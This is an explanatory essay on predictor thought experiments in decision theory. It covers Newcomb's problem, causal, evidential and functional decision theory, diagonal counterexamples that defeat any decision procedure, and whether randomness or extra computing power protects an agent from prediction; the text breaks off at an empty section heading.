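# Can an agent be judged by how it performs against a predictor that could target any decision procedure?

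## What are predictor thought experiments, and what is being judged in them?

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants. Philosophers test decision theories on small invented problems, some of which feature a predictor, a being that forecasts the agent's choice and sets the payoffs accordingly. When the agent chooses, it knows about the forecast and how the payoffs depend on it.

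The best-known predictor thought experiment is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and Robert Nozick introduced to philosophers in 1969. Nozick returned to it in 1974 and 1993 (Schmidtz and Wright, 2008, *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*). An agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and a closed box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the closed box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A reliable predictor has already forecast the choice and put the million in the closed box only if it forecast one-boxing. The predictor has since left, and nothing the agent does now can change what was put in the closed box.

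| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the closed box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In either column, two-boxing pays $1,000 more than one-boxing. Decision theorists say that it *dominates* one-boxing, because it pays more whatever the forecast was. But the forecast is usually right, so most agents end up either in the top left cell, with $1,000,000 for one-boxing, or in the bottom right, with $1,000 for two-boxing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* presents the problem as a conflict between two principles that had both seemed safe, choosing the dominant act and choosing the act with the highest expected value.

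### How accurate the predictor has to be

Suppose the predictor is right with probability p, whichever way the agent chooses. An agent who takes only the closed box finds the million with probability p, so the expected payoff, conditional on that choice, is 1,000,000p. An agent who takes both boxes always gets the $1,000, and gets the million too only when the predictor has made a mistake, so the conditional expectation is 1,000 + 1,000,000(1 − p). One-boxing has the higher figure when

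1,000,000p > 1,001,000 − 1,000,000p,

that is, when p > 1,001,000 / 2,000,000 = 0.5005.

One-boxing has the higher expected payoff even when the predictor is only slightly more accurate than a coin flip. At 99 percent accuracy, the expected payoff is $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing. At 60 percent, the figures are $600,000 and $401,000. At exactly 50 percent, the forecast carries no information and two-boxing is ahead by $1,000.

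The predictor may be better at identifying one kind of chooser than the other. The philosopher David Lewis allowed for this in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979) by averaging the probability of a correct forecast given one-boxing, b, and the probability of a correct forecast given two-boxing, a. One-boxing then has an expectation of 1,000,000b and two-boxing has an expectation of 1,000 + 1,000,000(1 − a). One-boxing has the higher expectation when a + b is greater than 1 + r, where r is the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million, so the average accuracy has to exceed (1 + r)/2. If value is proportional to money, r is 0.001 and the threshold is again 0.5005. For someone who values a first thousand at more than a thousandth of the value of a million, r is larger and the threshold is slightly higher.

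To meet Lewis's threshold, a predictor must succeed with both one-boxers and two-boxers, because his measure averages its accuracy on the two groups. Suppose a predictor always forecasts one-boxing, in a population where nine people in ten take one box. It is right 90 percent of the time, but its average accuracy is (1 + 0)/2, or 0.5, which is below the threshold. An agent who knew how it worked should take both boxes according to any decision theory.

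### What CDT, EDT and FDT each compute

*Causal decision theory* (CDT) is the view that an agent should choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value. Let q be the agent's probability that the closed box is full. The choice cannot affect what is already in the box, so a causal decision theorist uses the same q for both options. The expected value of one-boxing is then $1,000,000q, and that of two-boxing is $1,000,000q + $1,000, which is $1,000 more whatever q is. The predictor's accuracy p may influence q, but it does not change this difference, so causal decision theorists like Lewis take both boxes no matter how reliable the predictor is.

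*Evidential decision theory* (EDT) is the view that an agent should choose the act that would be the best news, meaning the one with the highest expected value conditional on the act. The calculation with p above uses EDT. Learning that one had taken only the closed box would be excellent news about its contents, so an agent who follows standard EDT takes one box.

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) proposed *functional decision theory* (FDT), under which an agent should choose as if setting the output of its decision procedure wherever anyone runs or simulates that procedure. To forecast well, the predictor must have something like a working model of the agent. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the model to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe doing the same sum. If both work, they give the same answer, though neither affects the other. An agent who follows FDT therefore compares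 only two scenarios: taking one box when the closed box is 99 percent likely to be full, and taking both when it is 99 percent likely to be empty. The expected payoffs are $990,000 and $11,000, so the agent takes one box.

EDT gives the same figures, so distinguishing the two theories requires another case. Yudkowsky and Soares use the smoking lesion, in which smoking is harmless but a certain lesion causes both a love of smoking and, nearly always, fatal cancer. An agent who follows standard EDT refrains from smoking, because smoking would be evidence of having the lesion. An agent who follows FDT smokes, because the lesion contains no model of the agent's reasoning whose output would match the agent's decision. FDT remains contested. In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), his published referee's report on the paper, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz explained why the account has trouble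 gaining ground in academic philosophy and, separately, why he thinks it is wrong.

### Why the predictor is Omega

Many writers call the predictor Omega. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, Omega is a superintelligence from another galaxy that sets down the boxes and flies off. It has been right on all 100 observed occasions, about both one-boxers and two-boxers. The reference pages of LessWrong, an online forum where much of this discussion has taken place, compare Omega to Laplace's demon, an imagined intellect that knows the state of every particle and can work out the future from it. Authors differ on whether Omega's predictions are perfect or nearly perfect. *Decision Theories*, a primer on the same forum, also describes Omega as honest.

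Each of these stipulations removes a reason to doubt the setup. If the predictor were a stage magician, a sensible agent would consider sleight of hand. If it were a shrewd gambler, the agent might hope it had guessed wrong, and if it were a liar, there might be no million at all. With Omega, the only odd feature left is that the payoff depends on a forecast of the very choice the agent is making. The three theories handle this feature differently.

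The problem doesn't need such a grand being, though, and Lewis gave a simpler version. The forecast can come before, during or after the choice, so long as the choice has no effect on it. Nobody has to think of it as a forecast, either. The million only has to depend on some process whose result *could* justify a prediction. His main example is a simulation, which puts a replica of the agent in a replica of the predicament to see what it does. The replica might be an atom-for-atom duplicate or a pattern of beads on an abacus, and it could be a rather poor one, given how low the threshold is.

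The predictor might be another human being, which is why Lewis titled his paper "Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem." In the prisoner's dilemma, two isolated people each gain by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both are better off if neither betrays than if both do. Each is a rough replica of the other, so one person's choice can serve as a prediction of the other's. Lewis told those who did not want to rely on intuitions about cases as outlandish as Newcomb's problem that prisoner's dilemmas are all too common in real life.

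According to LessWrong's *perfect predictor* page, people generally think perfect prediction is impossible, either because of quantum uncertainty or because nothing in our experience is perfectly accurate. Some writers respond by making the agent a computer program and giving the predictor access to its source code. This version deserves attention because someone can actually copy and run a program.

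### Choice, disposition, procedure, theory

If something has gone wrong when an agent gets only $1,000 from Omega, one could blame any of four things. People who argue about Newcomb's problem do not always blame the same one.

The narrowest thing to judge is a single choice, made after Omega has filled the boxes or left one empty. Here the causal decision theorist has a strong case for taking both boxes, because whatever the closed box contains, the agent gets $1,000 more by also taking the open box.

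A disposition is a standing tendency to choose in a certain way. Omega has to detect the disposition because the agent has not yet chosen when Omega makes the forecast. Judging the disposition can give a different verdict from judging the choice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a causal decision theorist can consistently hold that an agent who expects to meet the predictor does well to cultivate a disposition to one-box, even though one-boxing itself is irrational. Schwarz gives a reason for separating the two. An agent who binds itself in advance turns its future self into something like an automaton, which executes the plan and no longer decides anything. Nearly everyone agrees that binding oneself before the forecast is wise, because doing so *causes* the million to be there. It is still an open question what an agent should do if it did not bind itself.

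A decision procedure is the method an agent uses to get from a description of the situation to a choice. Two agents can have the same disposition in Newcomb's problem but run different procedures. For example, one might calculate conditional expectations while the other looks up "Newcomb's problem" in a table and reads off "one box". Omega pays them the same because, as Yudkowsky emphasizes, it responds to the predicted choice and is indifferent to the reasoning behind it. But if the transparent box holds $999,500 and the predictor is still 99 percent accurate, two-boxing has the higher conditional expectation, $1,009,500 against $990,000. The first agent then switches to two-boxing, while the second still takes one box.

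A decision theory, finally, is a general rule about which choice is rational, and it does not fully specify a program. EDT, for example, leaves open where the agent's probabilities come from, how long it should deliberate, and what it should do if time runs out. Two procedures can therefore both be designed to follow EDT and still choose differently because one of them takes a shortcut. A theory may even require calculations that no machine could finish.

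A verdict on one of these does not automatically carry over to the next. With a 99 percent accurate predictor, one in a hundred one-boxers finds the closed box empty, which is no evidence against their disposition. A procedure can lose because it implements a sound theory badly. Yudkowsky gives the example of an AI that would two-box but can rewrite its own code. If it considers in advance that it might face Newcomb's problem, it will rewrite itself to one-box. So a procedure that always applies CDT at the moment of choice can be the wrong one to have, even by CDT's own standard.

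### The objection from a predictor that can beat anyone

The objection that concerns us is about procedures, and specifically about implementable ones. A procedure is implementable if some machine with finite memory could carry it out and return a choice in finite time. A person with pencil and paper can run such a procedure, and so can a computer. An agent that has to check infinitely many cases before it chooses is not running one. The restriction is mild, since every agent anyone has ever met satisfies it, but it has a consequence. If one machine can run a procedure to the end, then a second machine with a copy of the procedure and of its inputs can run it too, and if the second machine is fast enough it will finish first. (Procedures that toss coins complicate this.)

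Omega, in Newcomb's problem, uses its ability to predict agents to apply one rule to everybody. Another predictor might use that ability to thwart each agent. Suppose an agent must take exactly one of two closed boxes. The predictor runs a copy of the agent's procedure, sees which box the agent will take, and puts the million in the other. Every agent it can simulate gets nothing. A cleverer procedure doesn't help, because the predictor can run a copy of that one too.

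*The Unexpected Clanging*, a LessWrong post, describes a predictor, Omega, that simulates the agent in order to make it wrong. One commenter called the predicament "so obviously unsolvable" that they wanted to move on to something more interesting. Another suggested that the agent might exploit the limits of computation, and was told that "Omega has more processing power than you."

The objection generalizes from this. For any implementable procedure, someone could build a predictor that beats it. So an agent's loss to a predictor seems to show nothing about how well the agent decides, whether the agent is a two-boxer who gets $1,000 or a player who gets an empty box in the spiteful game.

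The last step is doubtful, because even if every procedure loses to *some* predictor, it doesn't follow that every procedure loses to *this* one. A procedure that consists of the single instruction "take only the closed box" does well against Newcomb's Omega, so a loss to Omega might well be evidence against a procedure. In the spiteful game, all predictable agents score zero, so we can't use the score to distinguish good procedures from bad ones. Still, a game with a fixed rule isn't necessarily a good test. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that one can always construct a dilemma that rewards a bad decision theory, and people who dispute whether Newcomb's problem is fair disagree about whether it is such a dilemma.

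How much of the objection holds depends on three questions. Should these thought experiments allow only a *rule-enforcing predictor*, who applies a payoff rule fixed and announced before it examines the agent, or also a *hostile predictor*, who uses what it knows about the agent to make the result as bad as it can? If hostile predictors are allowed, raw winnings look like a poor measure of the agent, so what should we compare its result with? If some of these games are unwinnable by design, what can anyone learn from playing them?

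## Can a predictor defeat every decision procedure that can be implemented?

For any implementable procedure, there is a decision problem in which it earns less than a simple rival. The proof is short and works with a predictor far less powerful than Omega. But the problem has to refer to the procedure it defeats, and other procedures usually do well on it. So a predictor can defeat every procedure if it can set a different problem for each, but no single problem of this kind defeats them all.

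### Skalse's two boxes

Skalse (2021) argues in *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses* that no decision theory can guarantee that its followers do at least as well as every other agent in every fair problem. A problem is fair if payoffs depend on what the agent does or would do, and not on which procedure produced the choice. To argue this for any proposed theory XDT, Skalse constructs a problem called DP(XDT) that mentions XDT by name.

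The agent sees two boxes, a transparent one holding $1,000 and an opaque one, and may take only one. Whoever prepared the boxes first worked out what XDT permits in this problem, then left the opaque box empty if XDT permits taking it and put $2,000 inside otherwise. The agent knows this rule. Whether this problem, DP(XDT), is itself fair is open to dispute, and Skalse assumes it is fair only for the sake of argument.

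The rule is about what XDT *permits* because a theory can be indifferent between two options. Skalse also assumes that a satisfactory theory always permits at least one option. Ratificationism, for example, sometimes permits none, because it requires a choice to still look best once the agent supposes that it has made that choice. If we set such theories aside, there are three possibilities.

If XDT permits only the transparent box, the opaque box holds $2,000, and an agent who follows XDT gets $1,000 from the transparent box. An agent who follows YDT, a rival theory that recommends the opposite of XDT in this problem, gets $2,000.

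If the only choice XDT permits is the opaque box, that box is empty and the XDT follower gets nothing. The YDT follower takes the transparent box and gets $1,000.

XDT might instead permit either box. The opaque box is again empty, since XDT permits taking it. If an XDT follower takes the opaque box with probability p, its expected payoff is $1,000(1 − p), or $500 if it tosses a fair coin. Here we let YDT recommend the transparent box, which pays $1,000 for certain. An XDT follower who is certain to take the transparent box will tie with the YDT follower, but another could follow XDT just as closely and take the empty box. So following XDT doesn't ensure that an agent does as well as everyone else.

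| What XDT permits | Opaque box holds | XDT follower gets | YDT follower gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparent box only | $2,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| Opaque box only | $0 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Either box | $0 | $1,000(1 − p) on average | $1,000 |

An XDT follower never gets more than $1,000, because the $2,000 is there only if XDT rules out taking it. This condition doesn't stop followers of other theories from taking the $2,000.

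As Skalse points out, the person filling the boxes only has to compute what XDT permits, which must be possible if anyone can use XDT. They don't have to predict the agent, so they can fill the boxes without knowing who is coming, and the contents are the same for every visitor. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, one-boxers and two-boxers usually find different amounts in the closed box.

XDT can coherently be run on a problem that mentions XDT. If an XDT agent tried to find out what the opaque box holds by simulating XDT in DP(XDT), the simulated agent would start the same simulation, and the process would never end. An implementable procedure has to stop at some point and return an answer, and that answer determines what goes in the box. A rival can run XDT, wait for it to finish and take the better box. It doesn't even need to simulate XDT, since one of the two fixed rules, "always take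 the transparent box" or "always take the opaque box", will get the most money available.

### Why repairs don't help

Most decision theories tell an agent what to do given its beliefs, so two followers with different prior probabilities can disagree about which box to take. "What XDT permits" may therefore have no single answer. Skalse handles this by writing the prior into the rule. For a theory ZDT and a prior D, the opaque box holds $2,000 only if ZDT does not permit agents with prior D to take it. An agent with that prior who follows ZDT is then in the same position as the XDT follower above. Followers with other priors may do fine, but one prior is enough to refute the claim that all followers of the theory do at least as well as everybody else.

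Another option is to amend the theory. Suppose XDT permits either box, and let XDT+ be the theory "follow XDT, except in DP(XDT), where you must take the transparent box". (Skalse's paper says the opaque box here, but under the stated rule that box is empty whenever XDT permits taking it.) Following XDT+ earns $1,000 in DP(XDT), which is as much as anyone can get. If XDT had permitted only the transparent box, the amendment could instead require the opaque box and earn $2,000, because the person filling the boxes consulted XDT, not XDT+.

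But XDT+ faces its own problem, DP(XDT+), in which the opaque box holds $2,000 only if XDT+ does not permit taking it. The exception for DP(XDT) does not cover this problem, so the same three cases apply. Adding a second exception gives a theory XDT++, which faces DP(XDT++). However many exceptions we add, the result is still a theory, and the recipe works on any theory.

### Earlier versions from LessWrong

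The idea is older than Skalse's paper. In 2012 a LessWrong user called drnickbone posted *Problematic Problems for TDT*, about timeless decision theory, Yudkowsky's forerunner of FDT. An agent running TDT treats its choice as linked to the choice of any simulation of it, so it takes one box in Newcomb's problem. Supporters hoped TDT would outperform CDT wherever somebody could predict the agent, but drnickbone found two problems in which it seems to do worse.

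In one of them, Omega sets out the usual two boxes and truthfully announces that it has already simulated an agent running TDT in this same problem. Omega put $1,000,000 in box B if the simulated agent took one box, and left it empty if the agent took both. Box A holds $1,000 either way. An agent running TDT reasons that its choice must match the simulation's, so it compares $1,000,000 with $1,000 and takes one box. An agent running CDT or EDT, whose choice isn't tied to the simulation's, can follow the same reasoning to conclude that the simulated agent took one box. Box B must therefore be full, so it takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000.

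The TDT agent gets only about a tenth of a percent less than its rival. But the argument still works if Omega puts any amount up to $1,000,000 in box A, so the rival can get up to twice as much as the TDT agent.

Commenters considered whether a small difference between programs could let an agent avoid defeat. Suppose two copies of TDT are identical except for a source code comment that names one "Alice" and the other "Bob". If Omega reveals that it simulated Alice, Bob can work out from the label that it isn't the simulated agent and take both boxes. This is the same repair as XDT+ and has the same defect, because Omega can simulate Bob next time. Slightly different versions of TDT that treat their choices as unlinked might also stop cooperating with each other in a prisoner's dilemma. Other commenters thought a good enough program could avoid this, because Alice and Bob face each other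 symmetrically in that game.

In a further variant that doesn't single out TDT, Omega tosses a coin to decide whether to simulate a TDT agent or a CDT agent. If CDT agents take both boxes, as they do in Newcomb's problem, box B is full half the time. A TDT agent, who takes only B, averages $500,000, and a CDT agent, who takes both, averages $501,000. The TDT agent earns less even though it does as well as it possibly could. If TDT also recommended taking both boxes, no simulated agent would ever take only B, so B would always be empty and everyone would get $1,000.

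In drnickbone's other problem, the agent may take exactly one of ten boxes, numbered 1 to 10. Omega has simulated a TDT agent in this problem and put $1,000,000 in the box that the simulated agent was least likely to take, using the lowest-numbered box if several tie. The TDT agent's chance of winning is therefore the smallest of its ten probabilities, which is at most 1/10 because they add up to 1. It does best by choosing uniformly at random. Every box then ties, the money goes into box 1, and the agent wins one time in ten, for an average of $100,000. A CDT agent can work this out and take box 1, winning every time. With a hundred boxes, the TDT agent averages $10,000 and the CDT agent still gets $1,000,000.

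The rival's perfect record depends on Omega getting the exact probabilities from the agent's program. The post describes Omega as running multiple simulations, but if Omega only counted the choices in a thousand runs of an agent who picks at random, some box would come out lowest by luck. That box usually wouldn't be box 1, so the rival would succeed little more than one time in ten.

### The Prejudiced Omega

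Another argument from LessWrong, the Prejudiced Omega Problem, uses an Omega that can simulate agents but can't read their source code. Suppose some computable theory does at least as well as every other theory in all fair problems, and someone builds an agent, BestDecisionAgent, to run it. Omega puts each agent through a simulated test of rationality. It then offers the agent a choice between $1 and a second sum, which is $100 if the agent behaved differently from BestDecisionAgent in the test and $2 if it behaved the same. BestDecisionAgent takes the $2. An agent that failed the test by behaving differently can take the $100, so the supposedly best theory isn't the best here.

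*How can we compare decision theories?*, a post on the same forum, applies this trick to any two decision theories. If the theories really differ, there must be a situation in which one recommends act A and the other act B. Omega simulates the agent in that situation and then offers it two envelopes. The right envelope holds $1,000. The left holds $1,000,000 if the simulated agent chose B and nothing if it chose A. Omega can make either theory win by swapping A and B.

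A weak point in these arguments is that Omega pays agents for what they did in a different situation. In the discussion of the Prejudiced Omega, one participant replied that the result should depend only on what the agent does in the problem at hand. A commenter on the envelope problem objected that the simulated agent did not know a million dollars depended on its choice, and would have taken that into account if it had.

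We can meet both complaints by making the offer itself the test. Suppose Omega simulates BestDecisionAgent facing this same offer. An agent who takes the second sum gets $100 if the simulated agent took the $1, and $2 if the simulated agent took the second sum. Let BestDecisionAgent take the $1 with probability p, independently in the simulation and in reality. Its expected payoff is

p² + 100p(1 − p) + p(1 − p) + 2(1 − p)² = −98p² + 97p + 2,

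which is highest at p = 97/196, where it comes to about $26. A rival that always takes the second sum expects 100p + 2(1 − p), which at that value of p is $50.50.

If BestDecisionAgent always took the second sum, p would be 0 and no agent could get more than $2, so none could beat it. But it would earn about $24 less, so in this problem an agent can't both earn the most available and guarantee that no other agent outperforms it.

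### Diagonalisation and Putnam's argument

Most of these constructions use diagonalisation. Suppose we have a numbered list of functions, f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on, each of which takes a whole number and returns a whole number. We can define a new function g by g(n) = fₙ(n) + 1. It differs from f₁ at 1, from f₂ at 2, and from every other function on the list at that function's own number, so g isn't on the list. If we write the functions as rows of a table and the inputs as columns, the values fₙ(n) lie along the diagonal.

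Skalse's argument does the same with decision theories as the rows and the problems that target them as the columns. Each diagonal entry pairs a theory with the problem that mentions it, and the payoff rule there rewards an answer other than the one the theory gives.

In 1963, the philosopher Hilary Putnam used diagonalisation to argue against Rudolf Carnap, who wanted a formula that defined how strongly evidence confirms a hypothesis. *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* (Sterkenburg, 2018) explains that Putnam thought of such a formula as the design for a learning machine. If there were one correct formula, a machine that followed it would be the "cleverest possible" learner. Putnam argued that no such machine can exist.

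To see why, imagine that the evidence is an endless string of 0s and 1s. Before each digit arrives, a prediction method looks at the digits so far and gives a probability that the next one is a 1. Putnam placed two demands on the method. It should eventually catch on to any pattern that a computer program could generate, and it should itself be something that a computer can run. No method can do both. Given any computable method M, we can build a sequence against it as follows:

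1. Run M before any digits have arrived. If it gives a probability above 0.5 to a 1, make the first digit 0. Otherwise make it 1.
2. Run M on the digits so far, and choose the next digit in the same way.
3. Keep going forever.

A computer can run M, so it can also carry out this recipe, which makes the sequence computable. But M never gives a probability above 0.5 to the digit that comes next, so it never learns to predict the sequence.

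We can try this on Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the probability of a 1 as the number of 1s so far plus one, divided by the number of digits so far plus two. Before any digits arrive, the estimate is 1/2, so our first digit is 1. The estimate rises to 2/3, so the next digit is 0. That brings the estimate back to 1/2, so the next digit is 1, after which the estimate is 3/5 and the next digit is 0. The sequence continues 1, 0, 1, 0 forever. This pattern is simple, but the rule never gives the correct next digit a probability above 1/2.

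Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, measures the failure by log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the method gave to the digit that came up. With logarithms to base 2, M loses at least 1 on every digit and so at least n after n digits. A predictor that runs the program for the sequence loses nothing, so M falls behind it without limit. Multiplying M's probabilities for the first n digits gives a joint probability of at most (1/2)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) states Putnam's result as the claim that every computable probability measure assigns probability zero to some computable sequence.

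Putnam thought that the problem was with formulas like Carnap's and that scientists could avoid it. Scientists propose hypotheses, and they can adopt the earliest proposal that still fits the data. If anyone ever proposes the true hypothesis, scientists will eventually settle on it. Sterkenburg argues that this method has the same problem. Its success depends on someone proposing the true hypothesis, and a version that a machine could run would need a specified source of hypotheses. That version would be a computable method, so there would be a sequence it can't learn.

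### The order of the quantifiers

In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg (2006) proves that for every computable predictor, there is a computable sequence on which it gets every digit wrong. Legg also proves that for every computable sequence, there is a computable predictor that gets every digit right, since we can build the program for the sequence into the predictor. These results are consistent because the sequence that defeats a predictor depends on the predictor, and no single computable sequence defeats every computable predictor.

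Legg's predictors return a definite digit, but letting them choose at random wouldn't help them much. The sequence can always use the digit that the predictor is less likely to guess, which keeps the predictor's success rate to about half at most. The ten-box problem has the same structure, with ten options instead of two.

Legg also shows that a longer predictor can learn more sequences. A predictor that can learn every sequence generated by programs of up to n bits must be roughly n bits long, and predictors of about that length exist. However, a program hardly longer than the predictor can still generate a sequence that defeats it.

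The position with decision procedures is similar. What the targeted problems establish is this:

*For every procedure P, there is a problem D and a rival R such that R earns more than P in D.*

They don't establish this:

*There is a problem D such that, for every procedure P, some rival R earns more than P in D.*

For problems like Skalse's, the second statement is false. Once we specify XDT, DP(XDT) is two boxes containing fixed amounts of money, one more than the other. No agent can do better than one whose whole procedure is to take the fuller box. Likewise, in drnickbone's ten-box problem, no procedure beats "take box 1". These procedures would do very badly on other problems, including the ones that target them.

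The same pattern appears in games without a predictor. *How can we compare decision theories?* gives the example of a prisoner's dilemma repeated many times. A strategy that ever cooperates does worse than it could have against an opponent who always defects. A strategy that opens by defecting does worse than it could have against Grim, an opponent who cooperates until the other player defects and then defects forever. Every strategy does at least one of these, so none is best against all opponents, even though there is a good reply to each of these two opponents alone.

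*LDT (and everything else) can be irrational*, another LessWrong post, gets a similar result from bargaining. Two players each name a whole dollar amount of at least $1. If the amounts total $10 or less, each player gets what they named, and otherwise both get nothing. The post then considers what any agent X does when its opponent is a rock with "$9" painted on it.

If X always gives in to the rock and names $1, the problem is to play against a copy of X. The rock gets $9 on this problem, while X averages at most $5 because it and its copy are alike and share at most $10. If X sometimes holds out for more than $1, the problem is to play against the rock. X then averages less than $1 because it gets nothing whenever it holds out, so a rock with "$1" painted on it does better. In either case a rock outperforms X, but the problem on which it does so depends on whether X always gives in.

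A commenter on *Problematic Problems for TDT* noted that Omega could read the source code of any theory "that could be implemented with finite resources" and create a scenario to break it. The commenter asked, "So what exactly are we supposed to learn by contemplating specific examples?" Omega could break any such theory if it may create a different scenario for each one, but Newcomb's problem wasn't created to break a particular theory, and its description doesn't mention one.

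In the spiteful game, the million always goes into the box the agent won't take. Unlike Skalse's problem, which targets one theory and produces a winner and a loser, this game targets every theory and ranks none above another.

### What the argument proves

The constructions prove that if targeted problems are included, no decision theory does at least as well as all others in every problem. Anyone who still wants to call one theory the best has to find a principled reason to exclude those problems or argue, as Skalse considers doing, that followers of XDT and YDT aren't really facing the same problem.

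They do not prove that no theory is better than another overall, because a theory could lose some games and still have the highest expected earnings over an agent's lifetime. Suppose that an agent meets DP(XDT) once in every thousand problems and XDT earns $1,000 less than YDT there, but $10 more in each of the other 999. XDT finishes $8,990 ahead. Someone made this point in reply to the Prejudiced Omega argument, arguing that the agent who wins the $100 does so by behaving differently in the rationality test, which may cost it more in other games.

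Whether it does depends on which problems agents face. At the end of his post, drnickbone asked whether anything like Omega was more likely to present agents with Newcomb's problem and prisoner's dilemmas, where TDT does well, or with the problems he had invented. The diagonal argument shows that the targeted problems exist, but not how common they are.

The argument also does not excuse any particular loss. If both of Skalse's boxes were transparent and an agent took the $1,000 instead of the $2,000, the fact that every procedure fails somewhere would not be a defence.

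## Can randomness or more computing power protect an agent?

In the spiteful game, the predictor runs a copy of the agent and puts the million in whichever of two boxes the copy doesn't take. An agent might try to avoid being predicted by doing so much computing that the predictor can't finish in time, or by tossing a coin, so that the agent and its copy may choose differently. More computing power protects the agent only if the agent ends up with more than the predictor, and in some problems the extra power makes the agent worse off. A coin guarantees the agent half the prize on average, as long as the predictor can't predict the toss.

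### What it costs to simulate an agent

Suppose an agent always chooses within T steps, where a step is one basic operation of its machine. A predictor can run the agent's program, but for each step it must also look up the next instruction, update its record of the agent's memory and keep count of the steps. The simulation therefore takes somewhat more than T steps. On a multi-tape Turing machine, a standard mathematical model of a computer, the efficient general method takes time proportional to T log T. On models closer to a real computer, it takes a constant multiple of T.

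An agent can't fully simulate a predictor that fully simulates it. If the agent's run takes A steps and includes a full run of the predictor, which takes P steps, then A is greater than P. But if the predictor's run also includes a full run of the agent, then P is greater than A. These can't both be true, so at least one must stop before its simulation of the other ends.

Commenters on *The Unexpected Clanging* discussed whether the halting problem could protect the agent. Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop. An agent might therefore try to trap Omega by doing something equivalent to simulating Omega. But if the agent has to answer by a deadline, Omega knows the agent's run will end by then and only needs a computer fast enough to finish the same run sooner.

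Sometimes a predictor can take a shortcut. If an agent counts to a billion and then takes box 1, anyone who reads its program can foresee the choice without counting. The time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns first proved in 1965, implies that no shortcut works for every program. For any time limit f(n) that a machine can keep track of, where n is the length of the input, there is a yes-or-no question that some machine can answer in about f(n) log f(n) steps but no machine can answer in far fewer than f(n).

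The proof uses diagonalisation again. Let D be a machine that takes the code of any machine M, runs M on that code for up to f(n) steps, and returns the opposite of M's answer. If M hasn't finished by then, D answers "no". Suppose that some much faster machine, N, always gave the same answers as D. If both machines are given N's code, N finishes within the limit, so D returns the opposite of N's answer, which contradicts the assumption. The log f(n) in the theorem accounts for the extra time the simulation takes.

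D is the spiteful predictor with a time limit. It contradicts every agent that chooses within that limit and needs only a little more time than the agent does, but an agent that takes longer to choose can escape it. Beating slower procedures requires a higher limit, and no finite limit is high enough to beat every implementable procedure.

### Scriven's avoider

Scriven argued in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965) that an agent with enough computing power could be impossible to predict, even in principle. The argument concerns an avoider, someone with at least two options whose overriding aim is to do something other than what a predictor has predicted. The avoider knows all the information the predictor is using and can work out what follows from it before choosing. If the information implies that the avoider will take option A, the avoider works this out and takes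 something else. So the information implies either a false prediction or no prediction.

A third person watching both could predict that the avoider will contradict the predictor. Scriven replied that the avoider may want to contradict the third person too, although an avoider with n options can contradict at most n − 1 predictors at once.

In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), Lewis and Richardson replied that Scriven's argument had a hidden premise. The predictor's failure is significant only if the predictor had enough computing power to finish its calculation. Otherwise, the failure shows only that this predictor was too weak for this avoider. The avoider also needs enough power to finish duplicating the predictor's calculation, and how much each needs depends on how much the other needs. Scriven assumed that some pair of amounts would let both finish. Lewis and Richardson call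 this the Compatibility Premise, and they found no reason to accept it.

No such pair exists for the step counts A and P above. Shortcuts don't make the premise consistent, either. If the predictor has perfect information, reasons perfectly and finishes, its prediction is correct, but that same prediction is false if the avoider also finishes and acts against it. The predictor can't fix this by anticipating the trick and reversing its forecast, because the avoider duplicates the reversal too.

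Without the premise, the outcome depends on which side can finish computing what the other will do. If only the predictor can, the avoider never learns the prediction and the predictor succeeds. If the predictor can't, it has to guess. For any avoider there could be a predictor strong enough to predict it, and for any predictor there could be an avoider strong enough to escape it. It doesn't follow that some avoider escapes every predictor. Legg's results about sequences have the same form.

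Lewis and Richardson also considered an avoider with no limits, which puts off choosing until it has either duplicated the prediction or found out that the predictor can't finish. This avoider would escape every limited predictor. But then predictors could be unlimited too. When two unlimited opponents meet, neither stops until it has finished, and if one did finish, the other eventually could too, which would make the Compatibility Premise true. If the premise is false, both must go on calculating forever. Lewis and Richardson denied that this was possible even in principle, and no implementable procedure could do it.

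### A computing race between strangers

Scriven's avoider has to know what the predictor knows, but Hibbard showed in *Adversarial Sequence Prediction* that a player with enough computing power can win without knowing its opponent's program in advance. In every round of his game, a predictor and an evader each produce a 0 or a 1 after seeing the other's earlier digits. The predictor wins the round if the digits match, and the evader wins if they differ.

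Hibbard proved that for any computable time limit that grows with the number of rounds, there is a predictor that learns to beat every evader that keeps within the limit, meaning that it wins every round from some point on. He also proved that there is an evader that does the same to every predictor that keeps within the limit.

The predictor simulates possible evaders. In round n, it runs every evader program up to a length that grows with n and keeps those that finish in time and reproduce everything the real evader has done so far. It then predicts the digit that the first remaining program outputs next. Eventually the list includes the real evader's program. A wrong program ahead of it can still make the predictor lose a round, but that program is then removed from the list. Only finitely many programs are ahead of the real one, so the predictor eventually stops making mistakes. Hibbard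 made the unbeatable evader by flipping the predictor's output digits.

This takes far more computing power than the opponents use. Hibbard cites an estimate that the universe has performed at most 10¹²⁰ elementary operations, and a limit of 2ⁿ steps exceeds that figure when n is above 400. A predictor built for this limit could learn any sequence our universe can generate, but nobody in our universe could run it.

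Hibbard also tried the game with small programs that learned from lookup tables. A program's table grew when it won a round and shrank when it lost. Over a broad range of settings, one side eventually took all the memory and kept it. When Hibbard had the programs choose at random more often, neither side could take everything.

### When more computing power hurts

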